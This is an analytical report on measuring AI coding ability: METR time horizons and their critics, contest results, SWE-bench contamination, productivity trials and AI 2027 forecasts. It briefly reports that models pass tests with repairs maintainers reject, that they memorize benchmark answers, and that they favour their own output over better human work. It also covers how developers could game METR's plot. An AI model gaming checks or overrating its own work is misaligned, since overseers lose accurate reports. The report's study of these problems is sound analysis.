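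The new tasks are harder than the old ones, so the two series shouldn't be joined. The increase from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is little more than one doubling in nine months, but it isn't good evidence of a sharp slowdown, because the tasks changed and the February interval extended to 66 hours. The 27-hour estimate is close to Cotra's January median, but it can't be used to judge which of her forecasts was better, because she was forecasting results on the older tasks.

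### Tasks that need judgement

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update also included work that no program can score. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

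AI models are getting better at this kind of work. METR rates the test designs of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas those of models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said he was not surprised by the models' weak results on them.

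"Useful to METR's staff" is a demanding standard, and many tests designed by people would presumably fail it too. Still, models do much better at programming. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. Wei's verifier's law predicts this difference, since no program can check whether an evaluation is useful.

### Extending the trend to a working year

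Forecasters often extend METR's trend to tasks that take a person a month or a year. The scenario *AI 2027* and later forecasts of a fully automated programmer do this too, with further adjustments. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times the 27-hour figure for November 2026, so reaching it takes a little over six doublings (2⁶ = 64).

| Horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
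|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 0.6 | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | autumn 2028 | mid-2030 |

These dates are for a 50% success rate. In the worked example, the 80% horizon was two doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. If that gap held, a model would reach 80% success on year-long tasks in spring 2029 at the faster pace and in autumn 2031 at the slower one.

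The forecast dates are not very sensitive to errors in today's level. If the estimate of 27 hours were ten times too high, models would need 3.3 more doublings, which would delay the date by a year at the faster pace and by almost two at the slower one. Using the slower pace instead of the faster one delays the date for year-long tasks by 21 months.

The doubling time may also change. Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four plausible growth curves to the version 1.1 data. The curves matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A forecaster therefore has to choose among such curves on other grounds, such as how fast developers can buy chips and how much AI contributes to research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI is probably already speeding up progress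 at Anthropic.

Time horizons may also become less meaningful as they get very long. Cotra points out that hardly anybody could split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the last, but a team would normally divide a year-long software project into parts that take weeks. If AI could divide projects as well as teams do, models with horizons of about 80 hours might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on large projects rely on a shared understanding that they never write down, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by how long a whole team would need.

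By March 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, tasks that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect and the instructions were unusually precise, but Cotra estimates that the time horizon on work like this was already over 100 hours.

### Why no horizon means "better than experts"

People also fail at long tasks, and METR's horizon is not adjusted for how often they do. A horizon of 27 hours, or of 2,000, therefore does not mark the point where AI overtakes human experts.

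Suppose skilled engineers complete 90% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 30-hour tasks, while a model completes 85% of the one-hour tasks and 45% of the 30-hour tasks. The model is worse than the engineers at short tasks and better at long ones, even though its 50% horizon is under 30 hours. Seeing this requires knowing the engineers' success rate at each length. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore argues that measuring horizons at a fixed success rate probably understates how fast models are approaching human level. It estimates that models would reach human level on METR's software tasks in early or late 2026, depending on how skilled the comparison group is. METR's November comparison with skilled people fits that forecast well.

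METR bases its task times on skilled professionals who are new to the project, not on the best engineers in the world. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model with a horizon of five hours based on the contractors' times might therefore have a horizon of less than one hour based on the maintainers' times.

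An employer also can't tell from a model's time horizon how much time the model would save. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that this requires data on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. A model that fails half the time at a five-hour task saves a lot of work if a test reveals the failures in seconds, but much less if an engineer has to spend an afternoon looking for them.

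### The criticism that the tasks are unrealistic

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, 2026) argues that METR's tasks are too unlike real work to support conclusions about AI replacing workers. Lee also thinks they are too well defined. A METR task has complete instructions and a program to score it, whereas an engineer at a company may have to find out what the customer wants and write code that suits the colleagues who will maintain it. METR's own *Notes* gives evidence for this concern, reporting that maintainers would reject about half of the code that passes the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark.

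METR's reply concerns the rate of progress more than the level. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the model is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the others. METR also found exponential growth on benchmarks in other fields. Witkin answers in Transformer that these benchmarks have the same faults as METR's tasks. Many of their figures for how long tasks take humans are guesses, and developers train their models hard for all of these benchmarks, so similar curves on ten of them are not independent evidence.

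Witkin is right about that, and human time is also a poor guide to difficulty in some fields. In METR's test on questions about videos, the time people needed hardly predicted whether models would succeed. The horizon works best on software, where human time correlates strongly with difficulty for models. But evidence from messier software tasks supports METR's claim about the rate of progress. Witkin's criticism is a reason to expect AI to take over ordinary programming work later than the chart suggests, but a weaker reason to expect slower progress.

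### The criticism that METR timed too few people

The longest tasks have the least human data. METR had no usable human completion time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used expert estimates instead. People had completed timed attempts at only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Collecting more times is expensive, since timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would mean paying specialists for 3,200 hours of work.

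Having so few tasks also makes the results easier to manipulate. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time. Solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon, and many of the tasks were about cybersecurity or training AI models, so a developer could train on similar problems. METR has responded mainly by adding tasks. With version 1.1, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

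*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times could affect models' time horizons. METR's calculation treats each time as exact and ignores people's failed attempts. If two engineers finish a task in 2 and 8 hours and two others give up, METR would record the geometric mean of the successful times, 4 hours. If the other two would have needed 16 hours each, the geometric mean for all four is 8 hours, and a model that solves the task should get credit for an 8-hour task. In METR's data, accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by between 28% and 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

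The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, so are all the horizons, and the slope of the line stays the same. The slope would change only if the error grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler points out that this could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers, which can't be checked with the public data. The longest human times would then be too short compared with the others, and models would have improved faster than METR reports.

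This is good evidence that the trend does not depend on a few inaccurate measurements of how long people took. It doesn't show whether the trend depends on the choice of tasks, and METR's revision in January shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mostly because the tasks changed. Modelling choices also matter. METR's Alexander Barry (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, writes that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. He expects such choices to matter more as AI models come to solve nearly all the tasks.

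### Whether each doubling is equally hard

METR's chart gives the same height to every doubling of the time a task takes people, whether from 3 minutes to 6 or from 10 hours to 20. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each doubling also adds the same amount of difficulty. They used a method from educational testing to estimate each task's difficulty from how the models did on it, and compared that with the time people needed.

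The difficulty of tasks for AI mostly rises in a straight line with the logarithm of their length, but a 30-minute task is barely harder than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, their predictions for held-back tasks improved on all 12 of their measures. Kwa had written in January that a flexible curve would be better, and that METR had kept the straight line partly to make its method easy to understand.

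The correction mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. So METR's chart seems to be a good record of how models' software ability has grown, even in the range where "minutes of human work" is a misleading unit.

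This helps people who use the chart to describe past progress more than those who extrapolate from it. The longest tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed take people about 30 hours, so their results can't show how difficulty rises beyond that. If it hardly rises between 100 and 1,000 hours, as Cotra's argument about dividing up projects suggests, models might cross that range within a few months. But if long projects contain a kind of work that models can't do at all, the trend could stall in that range.

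### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam concludes that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overstate what AI can do at real work. He compares the trend with data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on how often coding agents succeed at tasks that the company's researchers give them, and with similar data from Google. At 80% success, he estimates that the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, his ratios are 133 and 177.

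His extrapolated horizon for September is 26.7 hours, so the ratios imply that the internal 80% horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. But two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had announced a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. Both can be true if the system completes some tasks of that length but fails at more than a fifth of tasks that take half an hour.

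Naam's two figures don't measure the same thing, for several reasons.

The 26.7 hours is a conversion into METR's units, not a METR measurement. It is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. METR's update found horizons of up to 27 hours in November, but at 50% success. An 80% horizon is always shorter, so the converted figure seems too high, at least for METR's new tasks. With a curve like the one in the worked example, 27 hours at 50% would mean about 7 hours at 80%. That is 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, close to Naam's own ratio for matching models, so the ratio of 133 seems about four times too high.

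METR's 80% horizons are also uncertain. Kwa warns that they are not independent measurements, because a curve with only two parameters can't fit the top and the middle separately. Moss thinks the horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

One objection Naam lists among those he received is that some tasks inside a company may be impossible, for example because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If 15% of all tasks are impossible and the model in the worked example attempts them, it has to solve 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all tasks. Its 80% horizon then falls from one hour to 15 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only from 4 hours to 2.8 hours. A small share of impossible tasks can therefore account for much of the gap at 80% without the model being any less capable.

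OpenAI and METR may also measure task length against different people. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code. If those researchers are 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers, as METR's maintainers were, the same work would count as a much shorter task at OpenAI than at METR.

The gap at 50% success is a better comparison. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take people two to four hours. A logistic curve through that figure and the 12 minutes puts the 50% horizon at about two hours. METR's 27 hours is roughly 13 times as long, rather than 133 times. Results also vary too much with the type of work for a single horizon to describe them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of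 checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

Naam is right that METR's horizons are a poor estimate of what agents can do in a company, and OpenAI says its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. If AI's time horizon is 13 times shorter on real work than on METR's tasks and grows at the same rate, it is about 3.7 doublings behind. At the faster pace, AI would then be able to complete year-long tasks in late 2029 instead of autumn 2028. At the slower pace, it would do so in late 2032 instead of mid-2030.

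Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continued, the delay would be much longer than a year or two. But four months is a short period, and harder tasks could also have slowed the horizon's growth. According to OpenAI's September report, its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work.

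## Programming contests, coding benchmarks and measured work

In 2026 AI systems beat the world's best competitive programmers. Later that year Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its employees' tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. Whether AI already exceeds programmers therefore depends on how much of their work the comparison includes.

### Contests

At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. St. Petersburg State University won the 2025 final by solving 11 of the 12 problems, ahead of two teams that solved 10 (ICPC, 2025). OpenAI's system solved all 12. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that the system's first answer was right on 11 problems, that the hardest took nine submissions, and that OpenAI had not trained any model specifically for the contest. According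 to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), Google's Gemini solved 10 problems, including Problem C, the only one the winning team missed. ICPC now lists the 2026 finals for April 2027, so there is no 2026 result yet.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for school students, who compete individually on six problems worth 100 points each. An OpenAI system narrowly missed a bronze medal in 2024. In 2025, only five of the 330 contestants outscored OpenAI's system, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

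*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system from the chip company Nvidia scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics in August 2026. The best of nearly 400 students, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27 (Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026). Nvidia ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public, with no internet access and with the same limits on time and submissions as the students. The organisers didn't supervise the run, so the score is unofficial.

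The system relied heavily on trying many programs. The model wrote 200 for each problem, and other software picked ten that differed from one another and submitted them. The judges' computer returned a score for each part of the problem, and the model used those scores and its best programs to write another 200. This repeated until the fifth and last round, when the model wrote 1,000, for a total of 1,800 programs per problem, of which Nvidia submitted 50. The system used up to 760 chips. Renting all of them for both five-hour sessions would cost $38,000 at an assumed price of $5 per chip-hour.

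With one attempt per problem, the same model would have been an ordinary contestant. It averaged 52.8% on the 2025 problems, or about 317 points, while a gold medal required 438. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* describes a similar result for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model.

 

That 2026 paper gave GPT-5.5 one attempt at each of several IOI tasks, while students could submit up to 50 times per task and learn from the scores. The model scored below the average student on all but one task. In late October, two newer models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on the testing company Vals AI's set of IOI problems, according to *IOI* (2026). They cost about $5 and $6.50 per test, respectively. If the set includes published problems, the models may have seen solutions in training.

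The finalists at AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, are a tougher standard than students. In the heuristic division of its yearly finals, contestants look for the best solution to a problem with no known perfect answer. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won the division after ten hours, about 9.5% ahead of OpenAI's model (Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025)). The model beat all the other finalists. Before the next finals, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests against 804 people, spending $1,300 on computing.

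At the 2026 finals, OpenAI won both divisions. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem they thought would favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score. In the algorithm division, where answers must be exact, OpenAI's system had no internet access and solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. One of its developers told viewers that six months earlier the system could not have solved most of the problems.

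| Contest | Human opponents | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC 2025 | University teams | 12 of 12 problems | 11 |
| IOI 2025 | School students | Sixth place | First place |
| AtCoder heuristic 2025 | Invited finalists | 1.65 trillion points | 1.81 trillion points |
| AtCoder algorithm 2026 | 12 invited finalists | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
| IOI 2026 | School students | 535.4 points | 498.27 points |

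OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder event, but favorable conditions are unlikely to explain a 4,000-point margin. AI is now better than the best individuals at contest programming, at least with no limit on computing costs. Steinhardt had expected a 2030 model to outscore all but the very best people on such problems.

### How SWE-bench Verified works and why it lost its value

Contest programs are short, and nobody has to maintain them. SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in 2023, tests models on bugs in large programs that people use. Its makers built each problem from the public history of a Python project:

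1. They found a change that had resolved a bug report or feature request and had come with new tests.
2. They restored the code to its state just before the change.
3. They ran the tests on the old and new versions. Tests that failed before the change and passed after it show whether a repair works. Tests that passed both times show whether it breaks anything else.
4. A model gets the old code and the report, but not the tests, and edits the code. It solves the problem only if every test in both groups passes.

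At first, the best model solved about 2% of the problems. Some reports were too vague for anyone to know what the tests required, so in 2024 OpenAI had professional developers screen the problems and published 500 of the better ones as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on these rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% that October and 81% in November 2025.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Bug reports and repairs on public websites end up in training data, and OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory. It also examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16%). Some tests, for example, required a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned. An excellent engineer who couldn't guess the hidden requirements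 might therefore score about 84%, and a model that scores much higher may be remembering the answers. About 6.5% of the questions in the knowledge test MMLU also contain errors, so Lee puts the highest score possible without memorized answers at around 93%.

SWE-bench Pro, a successor from the company Scale AI, tests models on larger changes to more projects. Scores on it are also quickly approaching the maximum. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 80.3% of it, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* (2026). Scores are lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long jobs on a computer's command line. The software company MindStudio reports about 58% for GPT-6 Astra and 56% for Claude Fable 5.1.

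Opinions differ on how good the same models are at software. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". But Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 164 on Epoch AI's software index, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall on a benchmark of 206 specialist tasks, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it bad at software engineering in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

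SWE-bench scores can't show whether a model is better than an engineer because, although people have fixed every bug in the set, no single engineer seems to have attempted all 500.

### A repair that passes its tests and is still rejected

Maintainers would reject about half of the code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests, as METR found. An invented example shows how this can happen.

When someone types a price of "1,000" into a shop's website, the site reads it as 1, because the function that reads numbers stops at the comma. The invoice, order and refund pages all use this function, but the bug report mentions only invoices. The hidden tests enter "1,000" and "12,500" on the invoice page. An AI adds a line to that page that deletes commas before calling the function. The hidden tests and all the old ones pass, but the order and refund pages still misread prices with commas.

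The maintainer rejects the repair because the order and refund pages still read 1,000 as 1. Also, a German customer who types "3,50" for three and a half used to get an invoice for 3 and now gets one for 350. The website already stores each customer's number format, so the shared function should use it. That would correct all three pages and give the next programmer only one rule to learn.

Suppose the maintainer needs 60 minutes to fix a bug like this herself. With AI, she spends 5 minutes writing instructions and 15 reviewing the result, and if she rejects it, she fixes the bug herself. If she accepts half of the AI's fixes, her average is 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 minutes, a saving of 17%. If she accepts fewer than a third, AI makes her slower, even if every fix passes its tests.

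### Trials of how much time AI saves

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI made experienced developers faster. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

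The models of early 2025 are long out of date, and these developers knew their code unusually well, which left AI less to add. But they misjudged AI's effect on their own work by 39 percentage points, so surveys of how much time AI saves programmers are weak evidence.

When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial no longer measures the effect reliably.

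Selection can make the trial understate how much time AI saves. Developers must be willing to do any task they enter without AI if it is randomly assigned that way. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose that AI halves the time on 40 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60, so that it saves her 20% of her time overall. If she holds back 30 of the 40, the trial covers 70 tasks, AI helps with only 10 of them, and the measured saving is about 7%.

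Many developers now also run several agents at once. A developer who runs three agents on three tasks during the same two hours may record two hours for each task, despite working only two hours in total. Both problems make AI look less useful than it is. METR is trying other methods, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

### Why a share of code is not a measure of productivity

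Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Neither figure measures how much more useful work the engineers got done. Suppose an engineer used to spend 40% of her week writing code and 60% deciding what to build, reviewing colleagues' work and finding out why things failed. If AI writes all her code and this takes her no time, she finishes the same work in 60% of a week, so she is 1.67 times as productive. If checking the AI's code takes her another 10% of a week, she is 1.43 times as productive, even though AI still writes all the code.

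Counting code can also mislead because people ask for different code when it takes less effort to produce. Engineers may now request tests and one-off tools that nobody would have thought worth writing in 2024, and an AI may use 300 lines where a person would have used 100. The filing is good evidence that engineers at Anthropic have largely stopped typing code themselves, but a poor measure of how much faster their projects go.

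### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI avoided the problem of counting code by grading finished work. Its staff gave the models tasks from their own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of one another. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

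*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November results for six models. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

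An AI can average 82% and still fail every task because the grading gives partial credit. A report with accurate figures and clear charts may earn most of the points, but Epoch AI can't publish it if it misses the main finding.

This is a small test by one organisation, and much of the work isn't programming, so it is better evidence about the parts of an engineer's job that resemble research, such as choosing what to build, than about writing code. Hong and colleagues also note that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, which would help explain why two models with equal benchmark scores can be 17 points apart on real work.

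### Very large tasks that are easy to check

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that models can do far more than METR's measurements suggest when they can easily check their own work. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes his experiments, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6. He gave agents two software projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years. After one or two hours of written guidance from him and occasional reminders, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them.

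One project came close to beating a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free program of its kind. Both had low-quality code. Greenblatt doesn't name the projects, so others can't check his estimates. The C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself is a similar example that is public.

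His explanation is that an agent can first write a large set of tests and then work through the failures until its budget runs out. A failed test usually reveals any misunderstanding, so one bad decision rarely ruins the project. Easy checking therefore helps models while they work as well as during training. It helps most when the work consists of many small pieces. Programs that depend on a clever algorithm, or on many computers working together, are harder to build this way.

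Greenblatt estimated in March that models had a 50% chance of completing suitable tasks that take a person between a month and several years. He thought these tasks were about 20 times as long as the METR tasks models could complete, though he had expected them to be only 4 times as long. He thought tasks would have to be much shorter for models to have a 90% chance of success.

He also gave the agents an AI research task that involved improving something other people had already optimised. They made only a few days' progress, or slightly over a week's. They were bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Greenblatt thinks this kind of judgement is improving much more slowly than general ability. His agents' weaknesses closely resemble those that Epoch AI's staff found in newer models eight months later.

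### Human standards met and not met

AI has outperformed the best individuals at contest problems since 2026. On longer but self-contained coding tasks, it usually matches or beats the skilled professionals METR tested. It also writes large programs far more cheaply than a team could when tests can define what the program should do.

Nobody has shown that AI is better than the median professional at maintaining a large program, because tests miss much of what maintainers care about and no published comparison has put work by AI and by professionals through the same review. A fair comparison would give the same bugs to AI and to a project's regular engineers, then have other maintainers judge the repairs without knowing who wrote them. The rejected repairs in METR's study came from older models, so the newest models might do well.

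AI most clearly fails the standard of doing an engineer's whole job, which includes finding out what users need, choosing between designs, noticing when a result is not good enough and staying responsible for the program afterwards. On Epoch AI's test, the closest available to that standard, the best models of November 2026 did most of each task but finished none to an employee's standard.

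## AI 2027 and later forecasts of a fully automated programmer

AI can't yet do an engineer's whole job, but several forecasters expect it to replace an AI company's entire programming staff within a few years. The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder in March 2027 and uses it to speed up its own research, which leads to superintelligence by the end of the year. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has revised its forecasts several times since publication.

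### The superhuman coder and the Automated Coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the document behind the dates in AI 2027, defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task in AI research that an AI company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. A company with 200 research engineers could then run 6,000 copies, which together would do as much coding as 180,000 engineers as good as its best. The definition covers programming an experiment, but not thinking of it or deciding whether it is worth running.

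The AI Futures Project later switched to a weaker milestone, the Automated Coder. A leading AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For example, if its engineers could complete 100 projects a year without AI, the company would have an Automated Coder once AI could complete more than 100 a year without engineers. An AI that writes 90% of a company's code may still be far from this point if it needs engineers to direct it.

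The Automated Coder is a poor resolution criterion because no company is likely to face this choice, so outsiders would have to rely on what a company's managers say they would do. The figures for the superhuman coder are measurable, at least in principle. No company appears to have announced either milestone by December 2026.

### How Lifland and Jurkovic arrived at their dates

Their simpler method extends the trend in METR's time horizon. It goes as follows:

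1. **Starting point.** In March 2025 the best public model had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.
2. **Target.** Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six weeks of work on METR's tasks. Lifland thought it would need ten years, because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and the people METR timed were not the best engineers. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.
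3. **Doubling time.** They chose 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-term figure of seven months and faster recent growth.
4. **Shape of the curve.** Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant and a 45% chance of superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. He gave the other 10% to a slowdown.
5. **Adjustments.** They allowed for AI speeding up AI research, added about four months to make the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than the public does.

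Without the adjustments, the median figures give these dates:

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic: six weeks (250 hours) | 10 | Late 2028 | Summer 2027 |
| Lifland: ten years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |

Changing the shape of the curve shifts Lifland's date by three years. After making the adjustments and running the calculation many times with values drawn from their ranges, both forecasters got a median of 2027.

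They preferred a more complicated method that starts from RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of research engineering tasks such as making a program run faster on a chip. They estimated when AI would match the best human on it, then added the time needed to get from such a system to a superhuman coder. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the document, made its own estimates.

| What the system would still have to learn | Lifland (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
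|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Changes to programs of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Enough speed at a low enough cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything the forecasters had not thought of | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Lifland's figures add up to about 43 months and FutureSearch's to about 75. Both totals assume the 2024 pace of progress, so the actual time would be shorter if AI sped up research. The totals are rough guides to the forecasts, because the median of a sum of lopsided estimates is usually higher than the sum of their medians.

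Finally, the forecasters adjusted for anything both methods left out, such as wars, regulation or mistakes in the models. Their final medians for a superhuman coder were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch, all later than the scenario's date of 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work was 2028.

*AI 2027* uses the year 2027 because it was one of the most likely single years in its models, which is different from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a superhuman coder a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes The Guardian and other newspapers for comparing the old most likely year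 with a new median, which made a modest revision look large.

### titotal's criticism of the curve

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, is the most detailed criticism. It concentrates on the superexponential curve. If the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, then infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever horizon the curve starts from and whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs.

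A Reddit user had tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That adds 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. Lifland and Jurkovic had also treated the 10% as certain, even though it was a guess and had a large effect on the result.

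titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past very closely, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Other curves, each with a plausible story behind it, put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

Some of the faults were in presentation. The document showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement. Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander had also publicized a graph of time horizons as the scenario's prediction, although the model had not produced it.

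The critique also showed that the model implied implausible values for the past. These came partly from a programming error. The model assumed that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 and that a superhuman coder would speed it up by a factor of 8.5. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the factor should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06. As a result, the model had AI speeding up research much too early.

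### The authors' response

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of these points, and the group paid titotal $500 for finding them. Correcting the programming error alone delayed Lifland's median by about nine months. That correction and others, many of them from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved his median under the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

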